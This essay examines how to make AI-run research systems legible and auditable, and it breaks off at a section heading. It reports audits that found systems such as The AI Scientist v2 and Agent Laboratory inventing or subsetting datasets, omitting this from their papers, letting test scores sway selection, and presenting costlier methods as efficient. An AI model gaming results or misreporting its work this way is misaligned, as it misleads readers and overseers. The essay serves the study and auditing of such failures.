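# Making AI-run research legible, interpretable and auditable

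## What it means to make AI-run research inspectable, and why it matters

An AI research system is software that uses one or more AI models to carry out several stages of a research project, such as searching the literature, forming a hypothesis, running an experiment and writing the paper. Many papers call it an "AI scientist". The models are mostly large language models, which are trained on huge quantities of text and produce text or computer code in response to instructions. They work as agents, which means that each acts over many steps with tools such as a search engine, file storage or a program that executes code. The stages form a pipeline, each passing its output to the next.

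Scientists reading a colleague's paper usually assume that its authors watched the work happen, but when an AI pipeline produces the paper, there may be nobody who did. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of the field, rates current systems as strong at search, drafting and coding, but much weaker at validating results and dropping weak directions. It grades systems from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where AI completes research on its own. It puts today's integrated pipelines at L2, where AI executes much of the work but people still have to judge whether the methods and results are sound. How well they can judge this depends a good deal on the information they have to check the work with.

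### An invented study

Suppose a city's transport office asks an AI research system whether weather forecasts help predict how many bicycles people will hire the next day. A search agent retrieves forty papers and keeps twelve. A planning agent uses them to form the hypothesis that a model that already uses the season and the day of the week will make smaller errors if it also uses the rainfall forecast. A coding agent writes a script and runs it on two years of hire records. An analysis agent compares the errors, and a writing agent produces an eight-page paper. The paper's main finding is that adding the rainfall forecast reduces the average error by 9%, from 200 bicycles a day to 182.

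The paper contains the hypothesis, twelve references, a description of the model, a table of errors and a recommendation that the office buy forecast data. It does not show that the search agent discarded a paper that found no benefit from rainfall data, or that the 9% comes from the best of six versions of the model that the coding agent ran. The most serious omission is that the script matches each day's hires with the rain that actually fell that day, which nobody could have known the evening before, instead of a forecast. The writing agent described the data as "rainfall forecasts" because it worked from the plan and not the script. This description is a case of claim drift, an unresolved mismatch between a claim that a paper presents as supported and the source, code or experiment meant to support it.

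A reader could not discover any of this by rereading the paper, however carefully. Real systems have done comparable things. *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, an article in Undark, describes a test in which one system reported up to 100% accuracy on data that researchers had deliberately made too noisy for such accuracy.

The faults in the bicycle study are visible in the system's records, if it kept the right ones. These include the trace, which is the stored record of what the system did: prompts, messages, tool calls, code, outputs and times. They also include the artifacts, which are the saved products of each stage, such as the plan, the script and the table of errors. A claim in the paper has provenance if the system also recorded the chain from that claim back to the artifacts, sources and actions that produced it.

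### Legible, interpretable, auditable

Legibility is the degree to which a competent person can follow a step or result from what is in front of them. The bicycle paper is highly legible, since a transport planner can follow every sentence. But if the planner has only the paper, the study isn't auditable, because the planner can't check the 9%. It isn't interpretable either, because nobody can explain what went on inside the language models that produced that figure.

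Auditability is the degree to which an independent reviewer can check a claim from the records with much less effort than redoing the work. Instead of the paper, the system might deliver a forecasting formula with four thousand terms and a file that lists the formula's prediction for each day of the test period beside the real number of hires. A reviewer with a spreadsheet could recompute the average error in ten minutes, so the claim about the error is auditable even though no person can follow the formula and the models remain unexplained. But auditability applies to particular claims, and the same file doesn't show whether the rainfall figures came from forecasts.

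Interpretability is the degree to which people can explain a model's internal computation in terms they understand. Suppose that the forecasting model is a small neural network, and that a researcher works out what its parts compute: one unit responds to dry weekends, another to school holidays, and these two account for nearly all of the predictions. Suppose also that the system deleted its data and scripts and left a table with unlabelled columns as its only write-up. The researcher can now explain the computation, while nobody can follow the study or check its error figure. (One could try the same with the language models that ran the study, which are vastly larger.)

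### What a check may cost

How much effort may a check take before it stops being worth making? Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose an answer for deep research agents, which search the literature, use tools and write scientific reports. Such an agent is auditable if independent reviewers can verify the correctness of its claims with

E(verify) ≪ E(generate),

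that is, with far less effort than it takes to generate them. The reviewers may use only the agent's outputs, the sources that it cites and a structured record that links claims to evidence. If they have to run the experiments again, or reconstruct the reasoning from logs by hand, the system fails.

The definition doesn't say whose effort in producing the work counts, the machine's or a person's. Counting the machine's would be absurd, because a report written in minutes would have to be checkable in seconds, and the same report would become less auditable with every faster model. In their conclusion, Rasheed and colleagues use a more sensible reading and ask whether a person can verify a claim faster than they could redo the work. An analyst might need two weeks to redo the bicycle study. The study would meet the criterion if the analyst could confirm the 9% and find out where the rainfall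 data came from in half an hour, but not if that took eight days.

Rasheed and colleagues also propose four quantities to measure. Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to their sources. If the bicycle paper makes ten factual claims and eight have such a path, coverage is 0.8. Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim, so nine good citations out of twelve give 0.75. Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports. The bicycle paper omits the only conflict, over whether rainfall data helps at all, so it scores 0. Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the first three with a single worked example and did not run a trial with reviewers, so how many minutes a good record saves is still an open question.

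Good scores alone would not show that the bicycle study is correct. Its sentence about forecasts could be wrong even with a complete path from paper to table to script. But a reviewer could follow that path to the right line of the script, where the mistake would be easy to see.

Storing everything is not enough to make research inspectable. A log of the bicycle study might contain several thousand entries, listing every query, file and error message in chronological order. The faulty line would be among them, but a reviewer who suspected nothing would have no reason to look there. Some of what a reviewer wants to know is also missing from the log. Rasheed and colleagues discuss a case from an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, a system built by the company Sakana AI, which was meant to train a neural network with less computation without losing accuracy. The new method was more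 accurate, but it needed 23% more computation and 18% more time, and the resulting paper still presented it as a gain in efficiency. The log recorded what code ran and what it produced, but not how higher accuracy came to be treated as efficiency, because, they argue, that interpretation happened inside the language model. They report that the evaluators spent hours reconstructing the episode, about as much effort as the original research would have taken.

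Researchers wanted something better than a log before language models existed. Adam, a robot scientist at Aberystwyth University, ran growth experiments on yeast to find the genes that encode certain enzymes. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, explain that it drew hypotheses from a logical model of yeast metabolism, planned and ran the experiments, and interpreted the growth curves. It tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12. Its builders wanted a record of why and how Adam ran each experiment. *The Automation of Science* (2009), which announced Adam's results, describes a tree of over 10,000 research units, ten levels deep, that links 6.6 million measurements to their logical description. King, Liakata and colleagues (2011), in *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research*, trace one branch from the whole investigation,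 through the search for the gene behind one enzyme and a trial of the nutrient lysine, down to a single replicate with more than 300 observations. They note that a robot could record every movement it makes, but that it is important to record only the essential information, in a structured way.

Even a record like this has limits. After tests with 11 compounds, Adam concluded that the gene YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase. But the gene is involved in a protein kinase, which regulates metabolism, and that could explain the same growth pattern. Sparkes and colleagues count the conclusion as incorrect, though they allow that the gene may do both jobs. Adam's model of yeast did not include kinase control. The *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* includes files for this gene, but a reader could follow them all and still need outside knowledge of kinases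 to recognize the other explanation.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It argues that every factual statement in a machine-written paper should be traceable to a publication, a dataset, a recorded experiment, an executable analysis or a formally verified deduction, and that a machine-readable record should accompany the human-readable paper. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) is more optimistic, and refers to the "intrinsic auditability" of AI science because it may be possible to keep full reasoning traces, data and code. It is reasonable to expect that these can be stored, but a language model's reasoning trace may not give the real grounds for its conclusions. The trace contains the text the model wrote, whereas Adam's record could contain the inference itself because its hypotheses came from explicit logical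 rules.

### What inspectable steps are good for

The most obvious use is to find errors and where they happened. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. In the bicycle study, the false sentence is in the paper, but the mistake step came earlier, when the coding agent joined the hire records to the wrong rainfall table. The definition also distinguishes identifying the right agent from identifying the right step. If the coding agent revised its script fourteen times, someone who knows only that this agent made the mistake still has fourteen revisions to check.

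*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) found this kind of search subtle and labor-intensive, then tested whether language models could do it by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving it. Both papers start from tasks that have visibly failed, but research usually has no answer key, so a reviewer first has to notice that something is wrong.

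The timing of an inspection also matters. If a person had read the script before the analysis began, they could have fixed the error by changing one line. Once the paper exists, the table and the recommendation depend on that line, and perhaps a follow-up study does too. Many pipelines include a reviewing agent to catch such errors, but Rasheed and colleagues point out that it often works from the same evidence as the writing agent, so it can confirm that a paper is consistent and miss that the study answers the wrong question. They cite an analysis of 1,642 runs of multi-agent systems in which 44.2% of failures came from the planning stage, through misread or badly divided tasks. The analysis covered multi-agent systems in general, so the figure may not apply to research, but it is still a reason to read plans as well as results.

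When people want to change something halfway through a study, it is often a choice rather than an error. Staff at the transport office might see from the plan that the system will treat weekdays and holidays alike, and might know from experience that this is a bad idea. If they saw only the finished paper, they could only accept it or start again.

Someone has to answer for the claims in AI-run research. "Rainfall data improves the forecast" could refer to measured or predicted rain, and software can confirm the error figure on either reading. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) argues that where no algorithm can settle such a question, a person responsible for the claim has to decide which reading is meant and whether the check addressed it. It therefore asks for a report of which decisions the human made and which the AI made. Nihar Shah, a Carnegie Mellon University computer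 scientist interviewed by Undark, wants journals and conferences to audit the logs and generated code before they accept such work.

The stakes are higher when the research is about AI itself. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop about using AI to speed up AI development. It warns that as AI takes on more of this work, the work would likely produce fewer outputs that people can read, and competition between companies would leave less time for review. Companies would then find it harder to identify and prevent harms from their own systems. This warning assumes that automation goes far, and the participants disagreed widely about whether it will.

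### Understanding as an aim of science

Even a system that makes no errors and keeps a perfect record could fall short if part of the point of science is for people to understand the world.

Matthew Carter, in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), thinks that whether people can understand AI's findings will be the defining problem of the next era of science. He argues that an AI scientist has no intrinsic reason to stay within human concepts, just as the best chess engines have no reason to explain moves that grandmasters cannot fully understand. The rules of chess stay fixed, but a powerful scientific system could change the concepts in which people describe the world, and communities of such systems could develop their own conventions faster than anyone can follow. Yet a discovery becomes useful only as a therapy, a material or a policy. For that it has to pass through laboratories, clinics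 and regulators, and a result that nobody there can understand cannot be put to use. Carter treats this problem as separate from interpretability. He worries that people may not understand what the models produce, whether or not they can see inside them. To address this without slowing research, he wants places to store and question AI findings, systems built to explain rather than discover, and eventually a "translation layer" between human and AI science.

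This forecast rests largely on analogy. Carter's example of AI agents drifting away from English comes from Moltbook, a social network for agents that he considers much closer to slop than to science. He also says that most research groups still use AI to confirm or extend hypotheses that people thought of.

Carter fears results that people know they cannot understand, while Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, are concerned with results that people wrongly believe they understand. In the illusion of explanatory depth, for example, a planner with an accurate model of bicycle hire may feel able to explain why people cycle, although even the most accurate predictive model may bear little relation to the process that generated the data. Messeri and Crockett call this error the prediction–explanation fallacy. In the illusion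 of exploratory breadth, scientists mistake the hypotheses that AI tools can test for all possible hypotheses. In the illusion of objectivity, they suppose that the tool has no standpoint, or that it represents every standpoint, when it reflects those of its developers and training data. Messeri and Crockett fear a phase of science "in which we produce more but understand less". They add that when a field accumulates models that predict without explaining, errors become harder to recognise and to trace to their source.

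Their evidence comes mostly from psychology. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported that they understood it better themselves, though they had no basis for this. In others, people who had searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew. Extending these findings to professional scientists who use AI research systems is a plausible inference. If it holds, legible reports may not be enough, because people like simple, broad explanations, and these can make them feel they understand something when they don't.

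### The case for judging results alone

One objection is that people have never needed to understand a thing before using it. The transport office could run the model for a month and compare its forecasts with the bicycle counts. If the forecasts were good, no audit could establish that better. The trial would even expose the rainfall mistake, because the model would not have the next day's measured rain and its improvement would shrink or vanish. Anthropic's work with automated alignment researchers, a later case, also judges research by measured results.

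Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over more than 70 years, although, as Carter notes, nobody fully understands how it works. Chess players have become stronger than any earlier generation by studying engines whose play they cannot fully explain. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that systems that make full use of computation have repeatedly beaten systems designed around human knowledge. Carter concludes from this that AI scientists will probably do better without people in the loop, and he accepts that breakthroughs may require giving up some legibility. If he is right, requiring every step to be readable by people would slow discovery and might limit how far it can go. Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that some scientists already argue that accurate prediction should take priority over causal explanation.

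Much of this is right. Where a quick and decisive test exists, we should judge the research mainly by that test. *AutoResearch AI* similarly concludes that high autonomy is more credible where software can quickly run and check the products of research, and less so where validation comes late or ethical constraints apply. For example, trying an untested drug for a month could do far more harm than trying bicycle forecasts for a month.

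Metformin, though, is a weaker precedent than it looks. Carter points to the long chain of human work behind it, from herbal medicine and chemical purification to animal studies and clinical trials. Doctors cannot fully explain the drug, but they can look up how people tested it, so it is auditable without being fully explained. Sutton's lesson is about how systems reach their results, and one can let a system search in whatever way works best and still insist on a readable record of the test. Measured results still need such a record when the same system runs the experiment and reports the measurement. The 9% was also a measured result, and it was not useful until someone knew which rainfall had gone into it.

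## The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory: what the finished paper leaves out

The coding agent in the bicycle study ran six versions of its model, and the paper reported only the best result. The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, two open-source systems for machine-learning research, each have a component that makes this kind of choice. In 2025, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University audited both systems to see how they choose and whether a reader could tell from the finished paper.

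### How the two systems choose and run experiments

The AI Scientist v2 is the successor to the Sakana AI system whose paper presented a training method as efficient when it used more computing resources. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how the new system starts from a broad topic, drafts ideas that read like abstracts, and searches a literature database to check that they are new. It then runs experiments in four stages: it builds a simple prototype, tunes settings such as the learning rate, carries out the main experiments, and runs ablations, which change or remove parts of the method to see how much each contributes.

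Within each stage, the system grows a tree of attempts. Each attempt, or node, consists of a plan and a script, along with the running time, scores, graphs and any error message. If the script crashes, or if a model that can read images flags a problem with the graphs, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it later. Otherwise, it may add a child node that refines the attempt. A language model chooses which working nodes to develop based on their scores, how training went and the quality of the graphs. At the end of the stage, a language model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from there. The system reruns the chosen experiment several times with different random seeds to report an average.

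*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) starts from a person's idea. A "PhD" agent collects papers and agrees on a plan with a "Postdoc" agent, and two engineering agents prepare the data. A module called mle-solver then writes and runs the code for the experiment, and tries up to three times to repair it if it fails. Once the code runs, a language model reads the plan, the code and the output, and scores the program from 0 to 1 on how well it meets the plan's goals. The module keeps the highest-scoring programs and builds its next attempts on them. *AgentRxiv* (2025), which uses Agent Laboratory for its own experiments, notes that a language model's scores also guide the writing of the report.

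Language models can score papers higher than people do. When Schmidgall and colleagues had both review the finished papers, the language models gave them 6.1 out of 10 overall and the people gave them 3.8.

### The paper that passed review

The AI Scientist became widely known because one of its papers satisfied human reviewers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), published in Nature, describes the experiment. The team submitted three machine-written manuscripts to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. The workshop reviewed 43 papers, and its reviewers knew that AI had written some of them but not which. Two of the manuscripts fell short of acceptance. The third received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organizers said they would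 in all likelihood have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as planned for any machine-written paper.

Lu and colleagues report that the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, against 32% for the main conference, and they judged that none of their three papers was good enough for the main conference. They had also selected the most promising outputs at each stage, and chose the final three for their fit with the workshop's topic, working code and correct formatting. They argue that the same papers would have existed without this filtering, among others and at a greater total cost. That is true, but the one-in-three success rate applies to a hand-picked set, and the rate for everything the system wrote was presumably lower.

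The successful paper tested whether a penalty during training helps a neural network to handle new combinations of familiar parts, and found that it doesn't help much. The reviewers liked the honest negative result and wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should have worked. Yamada and colleagues, examining their own system's paper, found further problems: inaccurate captions, an unclear account of which part of the network the penalty applied to, and a possible overlap in the data. (If test examples also appear in the training data, the test is too easy.)

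Lu and colleagues also built an Automated Reviewer, which reads a manuscript and recommends acceptance or rejection. On past ICLR papers, its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, was 69%, or 66% on papers too recent for its model to have seen in training. Human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference scored 66%. Despite the similar scores, the Automated Reviewer recommended accepting 52% of the recent papers that ICLR had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers, though Lu and colleagues warn that the two sets of papers aren't strictly comparable. The Automated Reviewer's only input is the manuscript, which doesn't show how many experiments the system ran before choosing one to write about.

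### A task outside the training data

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) investigates what these systems do before they produce a paper. A well-known dataset would have been a poor test. Language models are trained on much of the internet, so a system might do well by reproducing published solutions, a problem known as contamination. A system might also pick the dataset because it is famous, and the auditors could not distinguish this from picking it because it is easy.

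So the auditors invented a task in which the AI research system has to develop a program that learns a hidden rule from labelled rows of symbols. Each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colors, and the rule determines whether a row is labelled "accept" or "reject". The rule might require both exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. Other conditions concern whether the number of some shape is even, or whether the first triangle comes before the first diamond. As far as the auditors know, nobody had published a similar task, and because they wrote the rules and generated the data, they could change one feature at a time.

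The data came in the three parts usual in machine learning. A program learns from the training set, and the researcher compares versions of it on the validation set. The researcher should use the test set only once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen version will do on new data.

### Datasets, hidden noise and metrics

Luo and colleagues first looked at which datasets the systems chose for their experiments. They made 20 datasets for the symbol task, from very easy to very hard, and gave them random five-letter names that didn't reveal the difficulty. They asked each system to pick four from a list that showed the best earlier score next to each name, and they shuffled the list for every run. Easier datasets had higher scores.

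Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. A random choice would pick those four about once in 4,800 attempts. When the auditors removed the earlier scores, the figure was still 79.6%. Because the list was in random order, choosing this way did not favor easy datasets, but it had no scientific basis either.

The AI Scientist v2, by contrast, shifted toward easier datasets when it could see the earlier scores. Without them, its choices were spread about evenly over the five levels of difficulty, with 18.0% at the easiest level. With them, the easiest level's share rose to 47.1%, and the combined share of the two hardest levels fell from 41.5% to 24.9%. These percentages come from the roughly one-third of its research ideas that named any datasets. The instructions may also have encouraged the shift, since they asked the system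 to justify its choice by how the datasets suited its "algorithm's strengths". That wording does not excuse the result, because a reader who saw four good scores on four unfamiliar datasets would not know that sixteen others existed.

To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set without telling the systems. A program that has learned the rule perfectly will be marked wrong on every flipped label, so it should score about 80% or 70%. A score well above that suggests that the program had access to the test labels, or that the test set is not the one the auditors supplied.

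The auditors ran each system twenty times, and neither used the test labels in training. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a short talk about the audit, Kasirzadeh (2025) says the systems did peek at test data, but the published results don't support this. Arguably worse than peeking, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up a new dataset in five runs, and in four of these it reported scores between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory did the same kind of thing twice, once explaining in its log that synthetic data would make training or prototyping faster. Neither of Agent Laboratory's papers mentioned the change, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes left it out too.

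An agent's instructions might lead it to do this. A prompt in *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark of academic integrity in such systems, forbids the agent to ask questions or to stop because data is missing, and tells it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. Inventing a dataset is one of the few ways to finish under these instructions.

For the test of metrics, the auditors defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. Shape-weighted accuracy is

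SWA = Σ Cₛ(i) · correct(i) / Σ Cₛ(i),

where Cₛ(i) is the number of different shapes in row i, and correct(i) is 1 if the program classified the row correctly and 0 if it did not. A row with four shapes therefore counts four times as much as a row with one. Color-weighted accuracy (CWA) does the same with colors. By mislabelling some of the rows with the most shapes, or the most colors, the auditors could make either measure look worse than the other. A dishonest researcher would then report only the better one.

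They did not find this pattern. When SWA came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported SWA alone in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which it was the less flattering measure. When CWA came first, it reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the condition, it used neither and substituted another measure, such as the training loss. These choices seem arbitrary rather than deceptive, but they still matter to readers, who will assume there was a reason for them.

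### Swapping the test scores

The auditors' last test was for post-hoc selection bias, which means choosing what to report after seeing the test results. Suppose six programs all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is scored on 500 test examples. If their errors are independent, the best of the six will, by luck, score about 82% on average, so a researcher who reports only that one overstates its accuracy by about two points. Rerunning the best program with new random starting values, as The AI Scientist v2 does, would correct for a lucky start, but not for a program that happens to suit those 500 examples.

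Both systems rely on a language model to judge finished experiments, and what it reads can include test scores. To find out whether these affect its choice, Luo and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They had each system carry out complete research projects on a noiseless version of the symbol task and log every trial.
2. From each project they took five candidate experiments with a clear order, so that candidate 1 was best on the training, validation and test sets alike and candidate 5 was worst on all three.
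3. They made a copy of each group of five and reversed the test scores. Candidate 1 now had the worst test score and candidate 5 the best, while the training and validation scores stayed as they were.
4. They gave both versions to the system's own judging component and noted which candidate it chose. With 20 projects and 10 repetitions, each system made 200 choices with the real scores and 200 with the swapped ones.

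The swap made a large difference. It should have made none, because a judge that follows the rules should prefer a candidate with a validation score of 90% to one with 70%, whatever their test scores.

| Candidate (1 = best in training and validation) | Agent Laboratory, real scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped | The AI Scientist v2, real scores | The AI Scientist v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
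| 1 | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose candidate 5 with the real scores, but chose it in almost half of the trials after the swap. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less, and it still chose candidate 1 most often, possibly because its judge scores each candidate separately. The judge in The AI Scientist v2 receives all five together and can compare their test scores directly.

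The experiment shows that test scores influence the selection, but not how much they inflate the results in real papers, because the auditors created a conflict between validation and test scores that would rarely be so extreme in practice. When the two mostly agree, as they did before the swap, considering test scores would usually not change the choice. But a system that tries hundreds of variants has far more chances to find one that scores well by luck than a person who tries six.

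Withholding the test scores from the judge until it has made its final choice looks like a simple fix. A newer language model might not use the scores even if it had them, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

### What an auditor finds with the logs

Luo and colleagues tested how much access to the logs and code helps in detecting these faults. They assembled 200 projects for each of the four faults, half with the fault and half without, and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each project had the fault. The model received only the task description, the paper and a list of things to look for in one condition, and also had the logs and code in the other.

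From the paper alone it was right 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. With the logs and code it was right 74% of the time, and its F1 score, which combines how many real faults it found with how many of its reports were correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. The biggest gain was for data leakage, from 45.5% to 80%, which makes sense because a line of code can show it directly. The smallest was for the choice of datasets, from 57.5% to 72.5%. (Luo and colleagues give a p-value below one in ten million for every fault. Their published percentages imply something nearer 0.002 for this one, which is still unlikely to be chance.)

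An accuracy of 74% is a real improvement, but the auditor is still far from dependable. It missed 22% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. Because half the projects in the experiment were faulty, the results understate how much of a problem false alarms would be at a conference. If a conference received 1,000 machine-written papers and 100 had a certain fault, the auditor would, at these rates, flag 78 of the faulty papers and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. It could help a person decide where to look first, but a conference shouldn't reject a paper because of a flag alone.

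Some details of the experiment suggest that a better auditor is possible, and others suggest that real cases would be harder. The prompt for selection bias, as printed, ends with a question about data leakage. This is probably a copying slip, and it may have lowered the score for that fault. On the other hand, the auditor was always told which fault to look for. For faults that were rare or absent in the systems' own work, Luo and colleagues planted examples by editing the code and the logs, and a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose naturally. They didn't test people on the same files, so the figures don't show how well a conference's human reviewers would do. DiscoveryAgent, a later case, takes the idea of an auditing agent further.

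All the language models in the audit date from 2025 or earlier. Luo and colleagues had to replace the model that wrote code for The AI Scientist v2 because its provider had retired it, and they warn against extending their results to other systems. More recent work has changed both the systems and the method of checking. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system that its developers ran at scale, gave 88 human reviewers the code, experiment logs and raw output behind the system's papers. The reviewers had to check each manuscript against these files for eight kinds of failure, including invented citations, unverifiable results and flawed experimental designs. *FARS* argues that this is necessary because reviewers cannot extend the usual assumption of good faith to machine-written papers. XCientist, also more recent, examines claim drift in papers by The AI Scientist and similar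 systems. It is unknown whether newer systems still choose by test score, but any developer could check using the code and data that Luo and colleagues have released.

### From disclosure to logs

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require complete logs and code with every paper an AI system produced autonomously, and to audit what they receive. Lu and colleagues withdrew their workshop paper partly because no clear standards existed for disclosing and evaluating such work. Sakana AI watermarks its machine-written papers and recommends that others do the same.

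Existing rules mostly concern who signs a paper and whether the authors disclose using AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* reports that publishers generally refuse to list AI systems as authors, because an author has to approve the paper and answer for it. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, agrees, and says scientists who use such agents must oversee them, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions about the work. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which compares several conferences' policies, the Conference on Language Modeling requires authors and reviewers to disclose substantive help from AI, while KDD, a data-mining conference, requires disclosure in reviewing and restricts sending manuscripts to outside services. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026)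 reports that SIGIR, an information retrieval conference, has begun asking reviewers to flag undue use of AI. The same paper notes that more than 50 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025 contained hundreds of invented references in total, and that their authors faced no tangible consequences.

Such rules may not achieve much. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) cites a study of 5,114 journals, about 70% of which had an AI policy. Signs of AI writing increased at a similar rate in journals with and without a policy. This does not prove that the policies are useless. As *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* points out, judging their effect would require knowing when each journal adopted its policy and what was happening before. But even perfect disclosure would not have helped much here. The statement "We used The AI Scientist v2" would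 be true and complete, but it would not reveal that the system had invented its dataset. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* also found that papers that disclose AI use do not reliably share their code or data.

In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, a Perspective in the December issue of PLOS Biology, Trattner (2026) argues that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. He proposes that researchers keep a short record of those choices as they work, more detailed than a one-line statement but less than a full log, so that others can check them. Such records are rare. The UC OSPO Network, a University of California open-source group, reviewed 547 environmental-science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested or which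 suggestions the researchers had accepted, revised or rejected. Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* observes that researchers may be unable to reconstruct what they did afterwards.

A decision record for the bicycle study might fit on one page, which a reviewer could read in five minutes. It would list the discarded paper and the six versions of the model. It would not reveal the confusion over rainfall, because nobody decided to use the wrong table. A reviewer needs the code to find mistakes like that.

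Some choices would also look fine in the record. Agent Laboratory had to justify its choice of datasets in every run, and a reviewer who saw one justification might find it sensible. The auditors found the preference for the first four names only by comparing hundreds of runs. Conferences can't do that with a single submission, so developers have to do this kind of testing, as Luo and colleagues recommend.

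### Volume, confidentiality and selective records

The most practical objection to compulsory logs is that nobody has time to read them. Peer review is already under strain. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* cites an analysis suggesting that AI may have written 21% of the reviews at ICLR, and reports that an automated reviewing tool received over 20,000 papers in its first week. *The Generative AI Gold Rush* uses the term "credibility debt" for work that authors pass on to readers, as when an author saves minutes by not checking a list of citations and readers then spend hours checking it. A thousand pages of raw logs could easily add to this work.

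The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) argues that demanding and vague disclosure requirements have already made researchers less open about AI, because they fear the consequences or are put off by the paperwork. Similarly, the International Science Council's principles (2026) say that a disclosure standard should be proportionate and should not become a box-ticking exercise or a means of punishment.

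These objections apply to requiring every author to submit all their records, but they are weaker against a rule for autonomous research. A scientist who used a chatbot to improve her grammar should not have to submit the conversation. But The AI Scientist v2 already saves a plan, a script and scores for every node, so submitting them would take the authors almost no extra work. The rule would be worthwhile even if a conference didn't read every log. It could check a sample, or consult a log when someone questions a result, which is impossible if the authors have deleted it. Reviewers could use the decision record to find where to start in the log.

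Software can do some of the checking. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) surveys systems in which agents try to reproduce a paper's results. One of them, Artisan, checks whether the agent calculated a number or just copied it from a file in the authors' repository. But some checks only recalculate a table from data that the authors supplied, without rerunning the experiment, so they would confirm a score of 100% on an invented dataset.

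The logs of a machine-learning experiment on public data contain few secrets, but a medical study's logs might contain patients' details, and a company's might reveal its next product. Using a commercial language model as the auditor would also mean sending the files to an outside service, which KDD restricts for manuscripts. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) proposes packaging prompts, outputs and logs as a structured "research object", and includes confidentiality, integrity and auditability among its requirements. Journals could also let a few reviewers inspect sensitive logs under restricted access, and could run the auditing model on their own computers. Readers would then have to trust those reviewers, as they already do with ordinary peer-reviewed papers. *Stay traceable*, guidance from the publisher Frontiers, is more cautious and advises researchers to keep auditable records and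 be prepared to share them if needed.

The same guidance includes prompts for having the AI tool write its own log entry at the end of a session. This is convenient, but the entry is the model's summary of what it did, and according to the guidance, models lose track of earlier instructions in long conversations. A reviewer would do better with files that the software saved automatically at each step.

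Selective records seem to me the most serious difficulty, because neither more reviewers nor better software would solve it.

Someone could run a system fifty times and submit the log of the one run that gave a good result. That log would be complete and accurate, but it would not show the selection bias. This can easily happen even with honest researchers. In the Nature study, the team filtered the system's outputs by hand, and the log of a single submitted run would not contain the papers they passed over. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes that researchers preserve rejected alternatives and human modifications, which would reveal this selection only if they comply.

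People can also alter logs. Luo and colleagues did so when they planted faults, changing the logs to match the edited code. A conference could make this harder by having authors register each run before it starts and send the log to an independent server during the run. Even then, an author could do fifty trial runs on another computer and register only the fifty-first.

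## A six-agent research pipeline: testing the parts before the whole

The people who build a research system can run it as often as they like and stop it partway to inspect its output, whereas a conference receives only one submission. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a pipeline that suits this kind of inspection because its stages pass on their work in files that a person can read. Trehan and Chopra used it to attempt four machine-learning projects. Three failed, and the fourth became a published paper.

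### Six agents and the files they share

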